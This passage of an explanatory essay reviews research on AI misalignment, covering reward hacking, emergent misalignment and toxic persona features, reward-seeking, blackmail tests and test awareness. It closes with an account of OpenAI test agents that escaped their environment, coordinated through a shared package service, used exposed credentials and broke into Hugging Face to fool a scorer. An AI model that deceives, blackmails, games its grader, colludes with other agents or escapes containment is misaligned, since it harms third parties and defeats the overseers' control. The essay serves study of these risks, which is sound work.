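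Such large differences between companies support the engineering view. If some developers can bring cheating down to a few per cent, it looks like a defect that better training can reduce rather than an inevitable result of greater capability.

In June, before these results, METR wrote that it was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The low figures for the newest models are good news if the models have stopped cheating, but a test for cheating can't rule out that they have become better at recognising tests.

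### Splitting error into bias and variance

A collection of incidents cannot show how often AI systems fail by steering towards the wrong outcome and how often they just blunder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

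Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average from run to run. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, or the share of the error that comes from inconsistency. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). To get the error of a run, we subtract A's numbers from the run's numbers, square each difference and add up the squares. The error is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

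If ten runs all choose B, the average answer is also (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared distance from A is 2, so bias² is 2. No run differs from the average, so the variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

If five runs choose A and five choose B, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Bias² is now 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each run's squared distance from the average is also 0.5, so the variance is 0.5. The total error is 1, and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

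If nine runs choose A and one chooses B, the average is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.02. The total error is 0.2 and the variance is 0.18, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. Whenever all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer, this version of error-incoherence equals the share of runs that were right. A model can therefore have a high figure because it rarely fails, even if it fails in the same way each time.

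Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version as a check. For most of their main results on multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on logarithms. The two versions gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested models that were close to the most capable available in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

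Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every kind of task. Because harder questions may need more reasoning, the researchers also compared runs on the same question that used more reasoning than usual with runs that used less. The longer runs were much less consistent but about as accurate. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay switched on, at least in that model.

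Larger models made fewer mistakes overall. In the Qwen3 family, the mistakes they still made on easy questions were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, larger models' mistakes were about as consistent as smaller models' or less so, though the data were noisy.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

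Averaging several answers to the same question made the models more consistent. An agent in the real world often can't do this, because it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such an accident could kill many people, but it would not be a takeover, because the AI would gain no control over anyone and would probably do something different the next day.

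### What a wrong answer says about goals

RobertM (2026) sharply criticized the study in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objecting that mistakes from lack of ability differ from mistakes that reflect what a system tends to pursue. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has high bias, but it has probably misunderstood the physics, and the bias doesn't mean it wants anything.

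This objection is correct, and it applies to inconsistent mistakes as well. If a model gives three different wrong answers to a physics question, we learn that it does not know the answer, but very little about what it would do with a bank account and a month to act on its own. The questions about safety are more relevant, but they record what a model reports about itself, and it may act differently.

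Error-incoherence also fails to detect rare, deliberate misbehaviour. An agent might do its work honestly nine times out of ten and copy itself to a server outside the company the tenth time. If we score these as two options, with honest work as the correct one, its error-incoherence is 0.9. It would look like a hot mess, even though every failure is identical and brings it closer to the same end. An agent that behaved perfectly during testing while waiting for a better opportunity would make no errors to measure.

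Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that people did not want. That is true of a system that misbehaves whenever it gets the same opportunity, but it doesn't cover one that misbehaves rarely or waits before misbehaving.

The two also disagreed about what a high share of variance would mean for a very capable model. RobertM imagined a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, and asked why that should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that if such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. This is a good point about takeover in particular, because taking control of a country would require many steps toward the same goal and probably many copies working together. Copies with different goals would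 interfere with each other.

The pattern found with longer reasoning is solid, but its cause is less certain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions might produce it. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the answer options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers in any model.

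The evidence on size is weaker. RobertM pointed out that in Gemma 3, another family of models, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons showed error-incoherence rising with intelligence. But those two are the experiment with the mathematical surface and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed.

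The researchers accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of their claims about superintelligence went too far, and they revised their summary. They still argue that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

Those trends come from models that are more than a year old, and even the low end of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was a task of several hours. To finish such a task, a model has to keep working towards one result. Its failures may be inconsistent, but a capable system pursuing the wrong objective would use the same abilities that let a model finish long tasks.

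### How one defect can steer a capable system

Hägele and colleagues recognise this problem, so they recommend worrying relatively more about reward hacking. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. Greater capability doesn't close the second gap, because the developers created it when they chose the reward, so it would make up more and more of the remaining error.

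The researchers' own experiments contain almost no gap of this kind, because they used multiple-choice questions with known right answers. The boat race does contain one. The agent made hardly any error if we judge it by its score, but it failed to finish the race in the same way every time, so by that measure its error was nearly all bias, and a better agent would only have circled the lagoon more efficiently.

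A defect in the reward has such a consistent effect because training uses the reward so often. Ziegler and colleagues typically trained GPT-2 on about two million scored attempts. A rater's occasional wrong clicks largely cancel out over so many attempts, but a reversed sign pushes every attempt in the same wrong direction. After training, every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same fault. If the copies' wrong goals come from one faulty reward, they are likely to agree, which weakens the hope that the copies would get in each other's way. Goals that arise from random variation may well clash.

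There is some evidence that recent training has this effect. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 different beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the program grading it would reward. When the grader would reward something its users or developers didn't want, o3 mostly chose what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on. Researchers have also found that training a model to cheat can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they call emergent misalignment.

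Rogero found that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but that the cheating has become more sophisticated. When developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands that agents were using to look up answers, the agents tried others. The imaginary waterworks agent did much the same when engineers closed its valve. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, faced with impossible tasks, attacked other companies' computers. Faulty programming is the cause in these cases, but people trying to stop such an agent would still have to deal with its attempts to get around them.

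### Bugs that break a system and bugs that redirect it

Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell a broken system from one directed at a different goal. They compare two explanations for the path a system takes in an unfamiliar situation, either that it is heading for some goal, possibly the wrong one, or that it is following a fixed pattern of moves with no goal.

They tried this on a simple grid with a start and a target. One program had learned to reach the place where the target used to be. When they moved the target, it went straight to the old place, and they calculated a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another program had only memorised a sequence of moves. When they moved its starting point, it got stuck, and the probability was about 7%. Both programs failed, but only the first still had its skills.

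A system that breaks can cause terrible accidents, but it also loses its abilities. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A takeover would also require a goal that reaches well beyond a maze or a boat race, and enough ability to overcome the people trying to correct the system. GPT-2 had neither, since it wrote only a couple of dozen word fragments at a time and its developers could discard it when they woke up.

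One minus sign made the difference between breaking GPT-2 and redirecting it. The penalty for unnatural text, which was there as a safeguard, still worked, so the model kept writing intact English while it learned to produce what people had rated worst. If the penalty had failed along with the rating, the model would have produced gibberish and the bug would have been harmless.

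## Can training produce bad intent that nobody wrote?

GPT-2 learned to write obscene text because the reversed sign made the reward favour it. Some later models became hostile even though nobody had rewarded hostility or written an example of it. Researchers had taught them one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong advice about cars, and the hostility then appeared in conversations about other things.

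A defect in training can therefore produce something that looks like bad intent, and experiments now show roughly how. They provide much less evidence on whether the result is a lasting aim, which an AI would need to take and keep control.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

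The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers, then asked the copies 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

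Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Expressing a wish for more power was not enough. Their scores therefore measure malicious or unethical answers better than the quiet search for resources that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in four fields, and it became misaligned in many of them. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model far less information than a written example does. Wang and colleagues suggest that so little information was enough because the model already contained something like the broad misbehaviour.

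Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for the code to teach a class on security. This model did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions. A helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher, but only a careless or hostile one would give it to someone who hadn't asked for it. The training seems to have taught the model both the answers and what sort of character gives them.

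### A toxic persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists down into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to some kind of text. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. They then "steered" the model with each feature by adding it to the activations or subtracting it, and watched how the answers changed.

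Ten features had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they turned it up in ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. When they turned it down in the misaligned copies, they misbehaved less. This suggests that the feature helped cause the bad behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm.

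The researchers trace the effect to the personas that a model learns in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, and strengthening a persona that enjoys giving bad advice is an efficient way to do this. The model then shows that persona's other habits too. Some reasoning models' outputs included names for the persona, such as "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT".

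The team reversed the effect in a copy that had become misaligned through insecure code by fine-tuning it on only about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When the team used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, 0.5% were misaligned. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had acquired a hostile goal and was protecting it. But Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

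The toxic persona could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers didn't appear until that share was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

### Tracing the villain to the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four models whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35% of a model's answers misaligned. Turning up one feature in Google's Gemma 3, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Turning up random features had almost no effect. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control, and one made a model write about the whole world worshipping it.

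The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. Villains, domination and harmful uses of power recurred in the highest-ranked texts. The researchers used these documents as a stand-in for the models' pretraining text, which the developers have not disclosed.

In the team's next experiment, fine-tuning on the documents, which people had written, did not reliably make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning did when a language model had first turned the same content into instructions and answers. This counts against the idea that villains in novels and films were enough to teach the models to be evil. A model may also have to see an assistant answering as a villain, although Vetter and colleagues could not rule out that something about the machine-written phrasing was responsible.

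### Collapse or erosion

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that bad fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters in general. They asked models to take on 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each, for a total of 30,000 answers from each version of a model. Ordinary GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code it did so in 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

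The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same persona. Across four families of models, consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. The damage was mostly limited to playing characters. The models lost no detectable general knowledge, and GPT-4o still got all 300 answers right on a simple test of following instructions.

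A model that consistently acted as one villainous character could in principle carry out a plan. A model whose characters have blurred together would be less able to pursue one aim for long, and closer to the "hot mess" that Hägele and colleagues described. Costa and Vicente think a model may change in both ways at once.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the bad fine-tuning adds nothing new and only wears away the model's earlier safety training. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen model: the pretrained model, the same model trained to be a good assistant, and that assistant fine-tuned on insecure code. Each version assigned a probability to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The pretrained and insecure-code versions assigned it similar, fairly high probabilities, while the good assistant assigned it a much lower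 one.

One of Wang's experiments seems to count against this account. It used a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training. This version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after it was fine-tuned on wrong advice. If the fine-tuning merely removed safety training, the model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. But it had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and the fine-tuning may have weakened that. On all these accounts, the misbehaviour draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

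### Learning to cheat on 103 problems

Companies don't deliberately train their models on bad advice, but reinforcement learning often rewards cheating by accident. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download.

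The researchers gave the model 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat. The model could end the program before any test ran, or recognise each test's input and return the output the test expected. The researchers ran the reinforcement learning five times with each version of the instructions. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly every time by the end.

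The researchers then gave the models three tests unrelated to programming. In one, the model learned that its company was about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it could use blackmail to stop this. In another, the model was a trading assistant that could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In the third, a second AI made up scenarios and judged the model's behaviour on eight measures. Jose and Stastny averaged all ten results into one score, where higher is worse. The models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

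Telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this. One version of the instructions said, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that hadn't. This technique, called inoculation prompting, works on the same principle as the request for insecure code to use in a class. A good assistant might also cheat if its developers had allowed it. The technique is not dependable, since another team tried it on other models and found no measurable benefit.

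Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but its stated opinion did not reliably predict how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, worse than the cheating models that had never seen the documents.

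The strength of the effect depends on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it deceived people more and interfered more with oversight. For anyone worried about losing control, this behaviour may matter more than plans to enslave humanity, because a system would have to evade oversight to take power.

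### Do stories about evil AI make models worse?

If models learn bad behavior from text, decades of stories about murderous computers might teach them that an AI is supposed to act that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four small language models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from text filtered to remove general discussion of AI and hostile passages about intelligent machines, including HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

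The researchers then put each model in thousands of situations as an AI assistant and offered it two choices. One asked the model to design its successor. It could make the successor loyal to its developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others:

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
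|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, and good examples had far more effect than bad ones. Even the worst of the four models chose the harmful option only about half the time, as a model choosing at random would. The extra documents about bad AI made no difference in situations they didn't cover.

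Filtering worked less well than adding documents about well-behaved AI, perhaps because it left the model with no examples of how to handle a dilemma. The added documents often showed a system considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose otherwise.

The experiment can't show how much of this is due to fiction, because the filter also removed news and research about AI, and the invented documents included papers and lectures as well as science fiction. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming *2001* or *Ex Machina* in particular.

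All four models then had the same further training to make them good assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AI still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Strangely, the model trained on extra text about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it.

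Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, could not use tools, and were not trained with reinforcement learning. They also trained each model only once because of the cost. OpenAI tried the documents on a model of its own, and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests with conversations and agents, it made little difference whether the model had read the good documents or the bad ones. There is therefore some evidence from small models that stories about evil AI could fulfil themselves, but much less from models like those people use.

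### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning uses a program called a grader to score a model's answers. If the model can work out what the grader rewards, it may learn to aim at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims.

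In the o3 experiment that Rogero described, the team worked around this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents said the opposite. If the model does whatever it thinks the grader prefers, the two copies should behave differently. The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

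They then tried it on versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The late version could behave honestly, and usually did when it thought honesty would score well.

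These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released, and the tests covered only programming and a few related tasks. But learning to cheat also strengthened reward-seeking in another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Training can spread a habit that the reward never mentions, as OpenAI's goblins showed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a fixed set of possible answers, it reduces to:

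Change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average of w

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less common. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more common. Suppose half of a model's answers are boastful, and they earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, w is 1.2 for the boastful ones and 0.8 for the others. The covariance is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so the share of boastful answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round, even if nobody rewarded boasting itself. In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompts and actions, traits rose or fell depending on whether they correlated with reward, as the equation predicts.

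Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower strategies because working out what the grader rewards can help in every kind of task, while a trick that works in only one kind is reinforced only when the model practises that task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing will favour such general strategies. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first. Developers also use variety to correct goal misgeneralisation, as when they moved the coin around in a few training levels, so the same remedy may encourage reward-seeking.

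A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily trying to rule anyone, and people have strong influence over it while they control the grader. Højmark and colleagues worry about situations where there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool, and that the model might try to take over the scoring process. They also distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Only the second has a reason to behave well until oversight no longer matters, and their method cannot tell the two apart.

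### Can developers train bad traits out?

In Anthropic's best-known test, an AI agent at a fictional company reads emails showing that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of an attempt to find the cause of this behaviour and remove it.

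They concluded that Claude's earlier training hadn't rewarded blackmail but hadn't done enough to prevent it, because nearly all of the safety training used ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story.

They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation. This cut the rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. Much less similar material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked best. It cut the rate to roughly 1% with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the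 largest set of scenarios, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose back to 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains from this sort of training survived later reinforcement learning. The contrast with OpenAI's disappointing results may be due to different documents, models or tests. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that training on documents explaining a model's intended values reduced misbehaviour in Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%, though nobody had tested whether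 the improvement would survive reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

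Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmless examples into harmful training data can confine misalignment to contexts that resemble the harmful examples, so standard tests miss it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

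They also revisited Wang's cure. They trained a model that had learned from insecure code on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, far more than the 120 that had seemed to be enough. It then looked almost perfect on the usual questions, but when the instructions told it to format its answer like a piece of code, it gave misaligned answers at about ten times the usual rate. That was still only 0.41%, so the training had removed most of the problem, but the usual questions had not revealed what was left.

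Inoculation prompting created its own triggers. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on facts that fitted Hitler's life, while instructing them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained models nearly always said they were Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Many also said so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Some models inoculated against insecure code misbehaved when told to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people, which is close to the wording xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. Ordinary GPT-4.1 did not react this way to the same instruction.

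Developers can greatly reduce bad traits in a model, and teaching it why an answer is right works better than drilling it on the answer. But when a model shows no sign of a trait in testing, developers cannot yet tell whether the trait is gone or would reappear with the right cue.

### Is the model only playing a role?

Sceptics say that none of this is intent. In their view, an inbox that contains an affair, a shutdown notice and a convenient email account resembles the plot of a thriller, and the model produces blackmail because that is how a thriller would continue.

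Kutasov and colleagues partly agree with this objection. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in a similar story had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The toxic persona also fits the objection, since it is a fictional character and sounds like one.

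But noticing that a scene is artificial doesn't always make a model behave worse. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when given the blackmail scenario, refused to blackmail Kyle and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but when Anthropic used a method that turns a model's activations into readable text, the result included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In an earlier study of other models, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added them. Test results could therefore exaggerate the danger, because a model may behave badly when it thinks it is in a story, or understate it, because a model may behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

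The objection also fits some experiments better than others. The late version of o3 broke its promise during a programming task that involved no villain, and its behaviour depended on what it predicted would score well. Calling "an assistant that pleases its grader" a role would stretch the word to cover any stable pattern of behaviour, and the objection would lose its force.

An experiment could do much to settle whether the models are role-playing. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method would work for other traits that are hard to measure because models recognise tests. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that scenes like Kyle's are always fiction, and another on documents saying that they come from real companies where people get hurt, then put both copies in the same scene. If the copy trained to treat the scene as real stopped blackmailing, the sceptics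 would be largely right. If it kept blackmailing, and pursued the same end under different names and in less theatrical settings, role-play would no longer be a good explanation.

The researchers would have to check that the documents had actually changed the model's beliefs, because Jose and Stastny's model expressed a view that did not protect it from what it learned later. They could check by reading the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

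Even if the sceptics were clearly right, that would be only partly reassuring, because a model with tools can do harm while playing a character. It would be much more reassuring about takeover. A character that appears when somebody mentions fishing and vanishes when the subject changes could do serious harm in an afternoon, but it would struggle to keep up a plan that took months.

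## What AI agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had designed the situation to tempt them, whereas Anthropic's researchers had invented Kyle and his affair for that purpose. The companies and computers were real, and the agents left long written records of their reasoning, so the attack is unusually good evidence about what capable agents pursue when nobody is watching closely.

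OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

### From a request for help to a break-in

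The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness that it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

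The agents shared one service, which supplied them with software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible realised it could leave messages there for other agents, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

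On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they copied some private data and four private collections of code.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

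Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes in the same service since 12 May, and an internal team noticed later that month. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

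### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. An agent with an impossible task could not honestly pass such a check. The group therefore set out to fool the scoring program, and hoped to learn how it worked from files on Hugging Face.

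These agents broke into another company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it. Any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruits. Most gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
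| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The exact figures may be off, because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. But one leading coordinator's behaviour fits them. It had hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the software in its own test. When other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack.

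### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the test for whichever agent ran them. Agents looked for volunteers, especially among those with little computing budget left. One volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and never reported back, and its record ends just after the attempt.

Another agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, and others urged it to go ahead. Like many volunteers, it had already seen the calculated flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify it for that. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A third agent promised to run an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours, and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word.

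One agent proposed that agents leave behind small programs to report how the scorer behaved after they submitted their work. Several did so at some risk to themselves, but the agent that proposed this removed its own program minutes before submitting because the program might have caused a failure.

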